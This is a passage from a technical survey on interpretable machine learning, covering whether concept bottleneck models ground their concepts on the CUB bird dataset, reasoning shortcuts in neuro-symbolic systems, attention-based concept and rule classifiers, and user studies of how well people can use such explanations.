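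When concepts are correlated, an encoder can be accurate without looking at the right region at all. Raman and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose s other concepts serve as clues to a hidden one. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and when it is present, the hidden concept has a particular value with probability at least 1 − α. An encoder that recognizes the clues perfectly and ignores the hidden concept can then have an error rate of at most

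α + (1 − β)^s

With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the error rate is below 5%. The second term is the chance that no clue is present, calculated as if the clues were independent. CUB has 112 concepts, many of which occur together in particular species, so an encoder can use many different clues. Raman and colleagues found that training on more combinations of concepts made the scores depend less on what else was in the image.

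### Labels copied to every bird of a species

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the way researchers label CUB also encourages ungrounded scores. In the original dataset, one paid annotator judged 312 attributes for each photograph and recorded how certain each judgement was. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and copied the resulting 112 attribute values to every photograph of that species. This corrects some individual mistakes, but it also marks legs as yellow in photographs that don't show them and erases differences between males and females.

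The copied labels agree with the annotations for individual photographs on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Counting only the judgements the annotators were certain about raises this only to about 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

A model that judged each photograph exactly as its annotator did would therefore score about 82% concept accuracy against the copied labels. Standard bottlenecks and CEMs reach about 95%, which they can do only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. When Saralajew and colleagues scored the same CEMs against the annotations for each photograph, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A program that identified the species and looked up its attributes would do about as well.

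Copying also makes the concepts seem more informative about species than they are. In Marcou and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier that received the true values of all 112 concepts identified every bird correctly, which is easy if each species has its own fixed list of values. Saralajew and colleagues instead trained three kinds of classifier on the annotations for individual photographs, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. Reported accuracies for bottlenecks and CEMs are commonly 70% or more.

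Saralajew and colleagues caution that a model with grounded concepts could score above 37.5%. Each photograph had only one annotator, and some annotators marked body and tail attributes when only the head was visible. Present-or-absent labels also discard details that a network can use, such as how strongly a beak curves. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough range, and don't take an accuracy of 70% as proof that a model's concepts are ungrounded. But the gap is large enough that anyone who credits the accuracy to the concepts should find out where the additional accuracy comes from.

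### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Some of the information a model uses to predict the species bypasses its concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone, and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's. They call the difference the bypass gap.

| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Bypass gap (points) |
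|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Copied within species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| CEM | For each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | Copied within species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | For each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A probe on the CEM's internal vectors reached 75.0% with copied labels and 68.6% with labels for each photograph. The vectors therefore contain the information missing from the scores, and the CEM passes these vectors to its label predictor. A plain bottleneck has no second path to the label predictor, so its smaller gap is harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues note that the bottleneck's label predictor was trained together with the encoder and the probe afterwards, which may explain part of the difference.

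The bypass explains only a small part of the excess over 37.5%, because with copied labels the concept scores alone are enough to identify about 69% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues trained models with different designs to find out how information about the species gets into the scores. The most important design choice was how much of the photograph each internal feature could depend on. An ordinary image network combines information from most or all of the picture, while BagNet, the alternative they used, computes each feature from a small square patch. The models in the table were trained only to predict the copied concept labels.

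| What each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ordinary network's scores comes from beyond a local patch. Some of the lost information was probably evidence a person would use, since a patch 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image can't show the shape of a whole bird, and concept accuracy fell too. The networks also differ in more than patch size, so the drop from 72% to 43% doesn't measure exactly how much the model depended on the wrong evidence.

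Training on species labels as well as concepts made the concept scores better for identifying species, raising the probe's accuracy for 33-pixel patches from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. In a standard bottleneck, a longer internal vector pushed many concept scores to their limits at once, regardless of its direction. Removing the effect of length from the scores cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

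The 33-pixel model's accuracy of 43% is close to what the annotations for individual photographs support, so the model might be reading its concepts from the right body parts. Saralajew and colleagues could check this because each of the model's scores comes from one known patch. They counted how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept describes.

| Part the concept describes | Trained on copied labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
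|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With copied labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. This is expected because the head is highly distinctive of the species, and the species determines every copied label. Labels for each photograph vary within a species, so the head predicts them less reliably. Labeling each photograph did not solve the problem for tails and legs, which are small and often hard to see. The test included only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, so it did not examine false alarms.

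CEMs don't provide a patch for each score, so Saralajew and colleagues tested them by blurring the body part that a concept describes. The concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated body part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone comparing the displays from before and after the blurring would see a new label next to almost the same concept scores, with nothing to explain the change.

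The 33-pixel model's scores fell by an average of 0.437 in this test, on a scale from −1 to 1, and by much less when a random area was blurred. The model relied more on the head than on other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by 0.135. The two models use different scales and different image networks, so their drops are not directly comparable.

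The audit covers only CUB. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful when a concept list is incomplete, but they object to crediting the concepts with accuracy that may come from elsewhere.

### Correct rules with the wrong concepts

The models in the audit learned from concept labels. Without such labels, a system can get the concepts wrong and still get every final label right. This is a risk in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network assigns values to concepts, and rules supplied by people then determine the label. Developers usually train these systems on final labels alone because labeling concepts is expensive, and many have assumed that the rules would force the network to learn the intended concepts.

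A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that nevertheless produces the right labels under the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a small example. A network reads pictures of digits, and a fixed rule adds them up. The training data contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could learn to read each digit correctly, or it could learn this:

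| Digit in the picture | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network reads | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The first sum becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right. The error appears with 2 + 4, which the system reads as 4 + 3 = 7.

More data would help here, but it doesn't always. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The label is then the same for a pedestrian, a red light or both. The network can report any of these three combinations in any of the three situations and still get the label right, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. Only one is correct, and even unlimited data on when to stop wouldn't distinguish it from the other 26.

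In one of these assignments, the network labels every pedestrian as a red light. The car stops when it should, but the network's explanation is false. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would not stop for pedestrians during one.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) showed that many types of neuro-symbolic system can share the same shortcuts, and gave a way to count the shortcuts for a given task. If there are none, a system that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts, under certain assumptions. For example, the true concepts must determine the label, and the system must not be able to become more certain of a label by dividing probability among concept values that imply different labels.

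One way to eliminate shortcuts is to use rules under which each label can result from only one combination of concepts. This is rarely possible, since most tasks have many more combinations than labels. Another way is to restrict the network, for example by having the same network read each digit separately. If the training data includes 4 + 4 = 8, the network must read both 4s as the same digit, and only 4 gives 8 when doubled. If the data includes such a pair for every digit, no shortcuts remain.

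The same restriction doesn't remove every shortcut for the rule "one or the other but not both" applied to two binary digits. An unrestricted network has 15 shortcuts for this rule. Reading each digit separately with the same network leaves one, which swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses this kind of swap as a general test: a task has a shortcut if exchanging two concept values leaves all the rules satisfied. A task with no such exchange can still have a shortcut, because a shortcut can also rearrange more than two values.

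Another, less reliable remedy is to require the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example in which concepts met this requirement and were still wrong. Labeling some of the concepts is more direct, but expensive. Marconato and colleagues also describe systems that spread probability over several possible concept assignments. Such a system is uncertain about concepts that the labels do not determine, so the user can see which ones not to trust.

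A person can notice many shortcuts by comparing the stated concepts with the input, such as when the car reports a red light where there is none. This comparison wouldn't show that a model had inferred a correct "striped chest" from the head.

Other systems must also learn the rules, but they can score well without doing so. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) built a test from everyday photographs and ten rules about the objects in them. One rule requires a couch or chair and no person, and another requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. The test includes near misses, which differ from a correct example in one condition, such as a photograph with all three items for the second rule. The table shows accuracy on these near misses and balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative examples equal weight. Guessing would give 50%.

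| Source of the concepts | Label predictor | Balanced accuracy | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Small neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| True object labels | Linear formula | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| Pretrained object detector | Small neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Deep Concept Reasoner | 82.3% | 48.5% |
| CLIP | Linear formula | 84.7% | 28.1% |

All the models score well on balanced accuracy, because most negative examples lack the relevant objects and are easy to reject. Only the small neural network with true object labels did better than guessing on near misses. The linear formula failed even with perfect concepts because it can't express a rule such as "exactly two of three". A low score on near misses therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's concepts are wrong. But replacing the true labels with an object detector's output lowered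 the small neural network's accuracy on near misses from 94.3% to 48.5%, which suggests that errors in the concepts also matter. Steinmann and colleagues add that models could use shortcuts their test doesn't cover, such as relying on water to recognize a surfing scene.

### Testing a concept and correcting it

To find out whether a concept is grounded, an inspector has to change the evidence and see whether the score changes. This is easy for the phishing classifier. Deleting the deadline should lower the score for T, deleting another sentence of similar length should leave it about the same, and adding a deadline to a routine notice should raise it. For images, the inspector can cover or blur the relevant part, and should also cover random areas and unrelated parts for comparison, as Saralajew and colleagues did.

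A classifier's score can depend on the right part of an image but the wrong property of that part. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a network on colored digits in which each number always had the same color. It classified every training image correctly but only 23% of test images in which the colors no longer matched. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the saliency map highlighted the right object, the zero, but couldn't show that the network was using color instead of shape. An inspector therefore also needs examples in which the place stays the same and the property changes, such as a bird with its usual head and a plain chest.

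Concept accuracy is still worth measuring, but against labels for each input, and preferably on examples where concepts that usually occur together appear separately. Saralajew and colleagues recommend that developers also report how well a probe can predict the class label from the concept scores, and how well the annotated concepts alone predict it. These two numbers don't measure what evidence a score depends on, but they help an inspector judge how much of the model's accuracy its concepts could account for.

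An ungrounded concept can also make a correct intervention produce a wrong label. Suppose the score for T detects the greeting "Dear customer", which is common in mass fraud, and the label predictor has learned from these scores. It uses the earlier formula, 2T + 1.5A − 2.5O − 1, where A is a request to open an attachment and O is a routine operational tone. A fraudulent email has this greeting but no deadline, and the encoder gives it scores of 0.9 for T, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for O. The logit is 0.85 and the fraud probability is 0.70. A reader sees that there is no deadline and sets T to 0, which lowers the logit to −0.95 and the probability to 0.28. The label changes to "legitimate" because the correction, though right about the deadline, removed the model's evidence about the greeting.

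This problem is most likely with joint or sequential training, because independent training fits the label predictor to true concept values, the same values the reader supplies. Saralajew and colleagues argue that this danger exists but did not test interventions. Koh and colleagues' experiments on birds don't settle whether it does, because they took the corrected values from the species' list, so each correction also gave the model information about the species. A person looking at the photograph would disagree with that list on roughly one concept in five.

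## Models that put attention inside a concept or rule classifier

A reader of an attention heatmap has to guess what each highlighted word counted toward. An attention weight is more informative when it falls on something with a stated meaning, such as a named concept or a written rule, so some classifiers use attention inside a concept or rule model to weigh the concepts, find evidence for them, or choose a rule. A person can usually follow the calculation after the attention step, but a neural network still computes the attention weights.

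### Attention over named concepts

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaced the last layer of an image classifier with attention from parts of the image to concepts. The network divides the image into P patches and computes a vector for each. Each concept has a learned vector too, which is the same for every image. Comparing patch p with all the concepts gives attention weights α_pc that sum to one over the concepts. The relevance of concept c is its average weight over the patches, and the logit for label i is a weighted sum of the relevances:

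γ_c = (1/P) Σ_p α_pc

logit_i = Σ_c γ_c β_ci

The coefficient β_ci sets how strongly concept c counts toward label i. The polarity score played this role in the one-layer text classifier, but it changed with the text and was not shown in the heatmap. Here, β_ci depends only on the concept's learned vector, so developers can print all the coefficients before anyone uses the model. A birdwatcher could then check whether black wings count toward "scarlet tanager".

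Rigotti and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design. They prove that setting a concept's relevance to zero always lowers the probability of the label for which that concept has its largest coefficient. This follows from the formula, whatever the concept vectors respond to, so it doesn't show that the "black wing" concept responds to black wings.

The names get their meaning from an extra term in training:

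L = L_cls + λ‖A − H‖²

L_cls is the usual classification loss, A contains the model's attention weights, and H contains the weights it should have according to human annotations. In a test on photographs of 32 kinds of object, raising λ from 0 to 5 cut the mismatch with the annotated concepts from 0.246 to 0.060 and left accuracy at 61.2%. The proof also applies to the model with λ = 0, where nothing in training made the concepts match their names.

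On CUB, training with concept annotations improved accuracy to 88.0%. Rigotti and colleagues report a gain of 8.2 percentage points in their text, but their table implies 11.1. When they recolored a red cardinal blue, attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead" and the label changed to "indigo bunting". The concepts evidently respond to color, but recoloring the whole bird can't show whether the forehead concept depends on the forehead. Each patch's vector may already contain information from other patches, because a vision transformer mixes them before the model computes attention over concepts.

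The relevances are also easy to misread as concept scores. Because they sum to one, the model might assign time pressure a relevance of 0.9 in an email with only a deadline, but 0.45 in an email that also has an attachment request, even though the deadline is equally present in both. The relevances still sum to one when an email contains none of the listed concepts. The proof sets one relevance to zero without rescaling the rest, which the model never does. If the rest are rescaled, removing a concept can raise the probability of the label it favors, as dropping "attachment" did in the one-layer classifier.

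The displayed weights may not determine the label. The formula describes one attention head, but the experiments used several, and the published code averages the weights over heads for display. Suppose the concept "time pressure" has a coefficient of +2 in one head and −1 in another. If the heads give it weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it contributes 1.4 toward fraud. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, it contributes −0.4. The display shows 0.5 in both cases. Developers could fix this by displaying each concept's total contribution, which remains exact with any number of heads.

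### Attention that looks for the evidence

A Concept Transformer uses attention weights instead of concept scores. Other models keep the scores and use attention to compute them, so a person can see where the model found each concept.

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add a layer that produces a map of the image for each concept. An attention step combines these maps with a summary of the whole image to give the concept scores, and a linear formula computes the label. They tested the model on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in which people have outlined attributes such as horns and tails. The table compares it with two earlier concept bottlenecks, whose maps came from Grad-CAM, a separate saliency method. "Overlap" is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. "Inside the outline" is the share of the highlighted area that falls within the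 outline. The paper weights both measures by classification accuracy.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Overlap | Inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 40.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SL-CBM locates concepts better than the other models, but this depends on the measure. CSS is slightly ahead on overlap. SL-CBM is ahead on the share of its highlighting that falls inside the outline, though more than half still falls outside. Zhang and colleagues introduced this second measure because large highlighted regions can inflate overlap scores, but a map that highlights only the tip of a horn would score very well on it.

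Interventions on CUB provide better evidence. They reduced SL-CBM's errors and made the other two models worse, which suggests that SL-CBM's label predictor uses the scores in a way closer to what their names imply. But a reader can't recompute a score from its map, because the summary of the whole image also affects the score. The score for "horn" could come partly from a recognizable face or a grassy background, even when the map highlights the horns.

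CoAt-CBM, which Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) present in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives every concept its own attention query. The query for concept i produces weights over the image's patches, and the model averages the patch vectors with these weights to get a vector e_i. The concept's score is the cosine similarity between e_i and t_i, a vector that a pretrained language encoder computes from the concept's description:

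s_i = (e_i · t_i) / (‖e_i‖ ‖t_i‖)

A linear formula then computes the label from the scores alone. An extra patch summarizes the whole image, so a query can get its information from that patch without locating anything.

In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues measured whether the highest-scoring concepts fit the image, not whether the attention falls on the right place. They asked GPT-4o to judge the fit and called the share of relevant concepts "concept discrimination relevance". They also trained a version without their contrastive loss, which pushes the scores of concepts listed for the image's class above those of all other concepts.

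| Dataset | Accuracy without the loss | With it | Relevant concepts without the loss | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 98.4% | 98.5% | 9.9% | 89.6% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 88.5% | 89.1% | 37.6% | 72.5% |
| SKIN-40 (skin diseases) | 81.8% | 82.5% | 52.6% | 77.2% |

The version without the loss has the same attention queries and the same readable formula. On CIFAR-10, it is almost as accurate, but about nine in ten of the concepts it presents as most important are irrelevant to the photograph. Giving each concept its own query is therefore not enough to make the query respond to that concept.

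The contrastive loss makes the displayed concepts much more plausible, but this may come from training the model on what is typical of each class. The loss treats every concept on a class's list as present in every image of that class, so it could encourage ungrounded scores in the same way as the copied labels on CUB. Another result also suggests that separate locations matter only moderately. When about ten concepts had to share each query, accuracy on CUB fell from 89.1% to 86.3%, still above the 85.5% of a linear classifier without concepts.

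*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLARITY, a text classifier that selects continuous passages, maps them to a list of concept scores, and predicts the label from those scores. For the phishing email, it might select "your account closes today" and, ideally, give time pressure a high score. With a small language model, CLARITY averaged 90.9% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 91.2% for a larger black-box model.

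Bailleux and colleagues tested whether the selected passages were enough to produce the same prediction. The model gave the same label from the passages alone in 88% of cases on average when they made up about 20% of the text. In the other 12%, the label depended on something that was not highlighted for the reader. This can happen because CLARITY computes its word vectors from the full text before it selects any passages. Ordinary attention was the weakest of the three selection methods. It preserved 81% of predictions, against 92% for a method based on gradients, and its selections agreed less with the passages people had marked.

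The concepts are harder to defend than the passages, because a person can check a highlighted passage against the email but has nothing to check a concept against. CLARITY's training rewards correct labels, short continuous passages, and concepts that are few and different from one another, but it never uses concept labels, so the concepts have names such as "Concept 12". That concept was highly active for restaurant reviews about food, service, ambience and noise alike. In an analysis of the ten most active concepts, all ten always occurred together. Changing any one of them left the predicted probability close to 1 in four of five examples, and in the fifth it was close to 0 whichever concept was changed. Bailleux and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts may work as a group and that this may make each one harder to interpret.

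CLARITY also has an optional bypass that passes the language model's own vectors to the label predictor.

### Attention that chooses a rule

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, use attention to select from a fixed set of rules. Their concept-based memory reasoner learns a rulebook for each label during training. In every rule, each concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For a new input, one network predicts the concepts and another, the selector, reads the raw input and gives each rule a weight. The weights sum to one, and the probability of the label is

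P(y = 1) = Σ_s w_s · (truth of rule s)

where w_s is the weight of rule s. The Deep Concept Reasoner, by contrast, writes a new rule for every input, so nobody can list its rules in advance.

Suppose the rulebook for fraud contains two rules about time pressure (T), attachment requests (A) and routine tone (O):

1. T and A and not O
2. A and O and not T

Debot and colleagues round concept scores to 0 or 1 in their experiments, so every rule is either true or false, and the formula adds up the weights of the true ones. The phishing email has T and A but not O, which makes rule 1 true and rule 2 false. If the selector gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the fraud probability is 0.9. For another email with the same concepts, the selector might assign weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.2. The explanation for the second email would be that rule 2 did not apply. As with the Deep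 Concept Reasoner, that is true but doesn't explain why the selector gave more weight to rule 2 when rule 1 applied.

The rulebook does limit the selector, because the concepts alone can rule out fraud. An email that satisfies neither rule gets the label "legitimate" whatever the weights are. The concepts alone cannot establish fraud, however, because a guaranteed "fraudulent" label would require the email to satisfy both rules, which contradict each other.

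These limits allow developers to prove things about the model before anyone uses it. In a model trained on photographs of celebrities, every usable rule for "wavy hair" required that the person not be bald. Debot and colleagues could verify that the model would never predict wavy hair for someone it had scored as bald, whichever rule the selector chose. A heatmap can't support such a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, so the model could still predict wavy hair for a bald person if the concept encoder doesn't score that person as bald.

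If the rules are unsuitable, the selector alone can determine the prediction. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can match any neural network classifier, whatever the concepts are, using a rule that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector picks the always-true rule to answer yes and one of the other two that is false for the input to answer no. They note that the selector then becomes "a proxy for y", the label.

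To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the examples they are used for. A rule's fit is multiplied by 1 for each concept it matches, 0.5 for each concept it ignores and 0 for each it contradicts. For an email with T and A but not O, rule 1 scores 1 and an always-true rule scores 0.5³ = 0.125. But the reward applies only to positive examples, so the selector can still label an email legitimate by choosing any false rule, even one that has little to do with the email.

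On pairs of handwritten digits labeled with their sum, the memory reasoner found all the correct rules in every run and reached 97.3% accuracy. Debot and colleagues then removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, so a bottleneck that uses only the concepts can't distinguish 0 + 5 from 1 + 5. The best bottleneck reached 77.6% accuracy, while the memory reasoner reached 94.7%. The memory reasoner used rounded concept scores, so the extra information can't have come from their decimals. Its selector must have recognized the missing digits in the images and chosen rules accordingly.

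Developers could measure this dependence by checking how well the choice of rule predicts the label among inputs with identical concepts. If it predicts the label well, the selector adds information that the concepts lack, and the rule shown to the user is only part of the reason for the prediction.

### Rules for the concepts themselves

In the 2024 model, a neural network still predicts all the concepts directly. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of rules to predicting concepts. A network predicts a few source concepts from the input, and rules predict the others, with each concept depending only on concepts earlier in a learned order. The model predicted concepts about as accurately as models without such rules.

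Some of the learned rules reveal ungrounded concepts. One rule for birds infers a black throat from the absence of a yellow one. In a model for everyday objects, "hooves" follows from "long neck", and "engines" from "four wheels". A plain bottleneck could rely on the same associations without anyone knowing, whereas here a person who sees "hooves" in the explanation can also see that it was inferred from "long neck".

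The explanation is still incomplete, because the selector for each concept receives a vector computed from the whole input as well as the earlier concepts. The 2025 paper proves that the selector can produce any answer with just two opposite rules. In the email classifier, these could be "T if A" and "T if not A". When the email contains a request to open an attachment, the selector can choose the first rule to predict time pressure or the second to predict none. Either rule would be a poor account of whether there was a deadline. The bird model also has five rules for each of 112 concepts, a total of up to 560, which is far more than most people would check.

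Correcting one concept can change others that depend on it, so corrections spread further than in a plain bottleneck. In Debot and colleagues' tests, interventions therefore improved concept accuracy much more than in a network that predicts each concept separately. This spread also makes the effects of a correction harder to work out by hand. Someone who corrects A can calculate what the current rule for T would now give, but can't tell whether the selector will switch to a different rule.

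## What people can do with each kind of explanation

An explanation can be true and, in principle, simple enough to follow, but still not help the people who receive it. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people explanations and a task, usually predicting the model's output, finding its faults, or making a decision with its help. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. For example, someone who can predict exactly when the phishing classifier will output "fraudulent" may still be unable to tell which emails are fraudulent.

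### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether attention highlights help people predict a model's labels. They gave 30 crowdworkers, in three groups, 60 film reviews each. For 40 of the reviews, the crowdworkers saw the label a BERT model had chosen, along with highlighted words that were supposed to explain it. The crowdworkers then guessed the model's label for the other 20, without highlights. The model had mislabelled half of the reviews, so people could not succeed just by judging the reviews correctly.

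People who had seen words chosen by attention guessed right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for randomly chosen words. None of the differences was statistically significant. With only about ten people per group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, but the results give no sign that attention helped. Hase and Bansal's students, who learned from 16 or 32 examples, also showed few clear improvements.

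Pruthi and colleagues left out the highlights during the test because highlights can give the answer away. If a program marked the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, people could guess perfectly without learning anything about the model.

An automated version of the experiment used neural networks in place of the crowdworkers. These student networks learned to imitate the film-review model from thousands of its predictions, with the highlighted words as an extra training signal, and then had to predict its output without highlights. The table shows how often two of them succeeded. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.

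| Highlights used in training | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | Recurrent student without attention, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Attention did best with the BERT student. Training pushed that student's own attention weights toward the highlighted words, which may favor highlights that come from attention. Attention highlights also helped the recurrent student, which has no attention step. But random highlights raised its accuracy by 4.7 points, so only 2.3 of the 7 points it gained with attention highlights seem to come from which words were highlighted.

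Attention weights therefore contain some information about the model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests with a second network also suggested. A network can learn to extract it by training on thousands of examples, but people who have seen 40 reviews and already have opinions about what makes a review negative apparently can't, or can't do it well enough for a small study to detect.

A decision set states the model's behavior as rules, so people don't have to work it out from examples. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes such rules slow to use. They invented rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants could see the rules while answering three kinds of question: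 what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analyzed the answers of 367. Most of the people they excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows how many more seconds people took to answer correctly with each addition to the rules.

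| Addition to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. Increasing the number of these concepts from one to five added about 20 seconds, while going from the shortest rules to the longest added about 10. The effect of repeated conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new terms.

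People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when an intermediate concept had a name and a separate definition. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. For the phishing classifier, this would mean that people can use "if there is a deadline or a threat, and A, then fraudulent" more quickly than a rule about "coercion" with a definition of coercion above it. Every concept in a bottleneck is a named intermediate concept like "coercion", although "time pressure" is much more familiar than anything in the alien rules. Lage and colleagues leave the effect of familiarity to future work.

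None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably took extra time when they needed it, which a busy office worker might not do. People did make more mistakes when they had to say whether a changed fact would change the answer than when they only had to predict the recommendation. In the experiment on length, they also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Someone who asks whether an email would still count as fraudulent without its deadline is asking this harder kind of question.

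The form of the rules also affects how well people can use them. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 user study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. This is unsurprising, since a reader of a rule list has to remember that no earlier rule applied. But in a 2011 study of credit scoring, also cited by Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables to the other formats tested and were more accurate with them.

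A linear formula over concepts also shows how to get from the evidence to a label. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave 125 crowdworkers formulas with 8, 16 or 32 concepts that approximated an image classifier's output. The crowdworkers marked each concept, such as a bed or a lamp, as present or absent in each of ten photographs of scenes. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible labels, and the crowdworkers then chose the label they thought the classifier had given. A comparison group saw example images for each label instead.

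| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognized | Classifier's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often people's answers gave the classifier's label the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. Concepts had hardly any advantage over example images, which took less time.

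Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the formula gives the classifier's label when every concept is marked as it is in the dataset, so someone who matched the dataset on every concept would have scored 100%. Because the interface did the arithmetic, all the wrong predictions came from people judging differently from the dataset whether a concept was present. People also recognized a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, which suggests they would have trouble with the 112 attributes that bottlenecks for CUB commonly use.

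### Language models as substitutes for people

No user study seems to compare attention, concepts and rules on the same task. The percentages above come from different tasks, models and groups of people, so they cannot show which kind of explanation is best. A study with enough people to compare all three would be expensive, and some researchers have tried using language models instead of people.

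In automated simulatability, a language model reads a description of a classification task, some examples of a classifier's predictions, and explanations of those predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. If it does better with explanations than without, researchers count the explanations as useful. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues used this method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) to compare concepts, words highlighted by LIME, and written reasons. The explanations slightly improved predictions with three of the four language models, but made them worse with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

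Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet one given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Perhaps the same texts are hard for both models. On film reviews, the language models gave the correct label almost every time, with or without explanations.

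The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to scores. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method produced a concept for dentists that was described by words such as "scholarship" and "professor" and counted against the label. Another method's concept included "dentistry" and "teeth" and counted in favor of the label. The average score was 71% with both methods.

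One way to stop a language model from solving the task itself is to replace the labels with names such as "Class 1". But when Poché and colleagues did this, explanations whose only concept was the label's real name beat every genuine method. For the phishing classifier, such an explanation would be that an email is in Class 1 because of "fraud". This reveals what Class 1 means but not why the classifier assigned the email to it.

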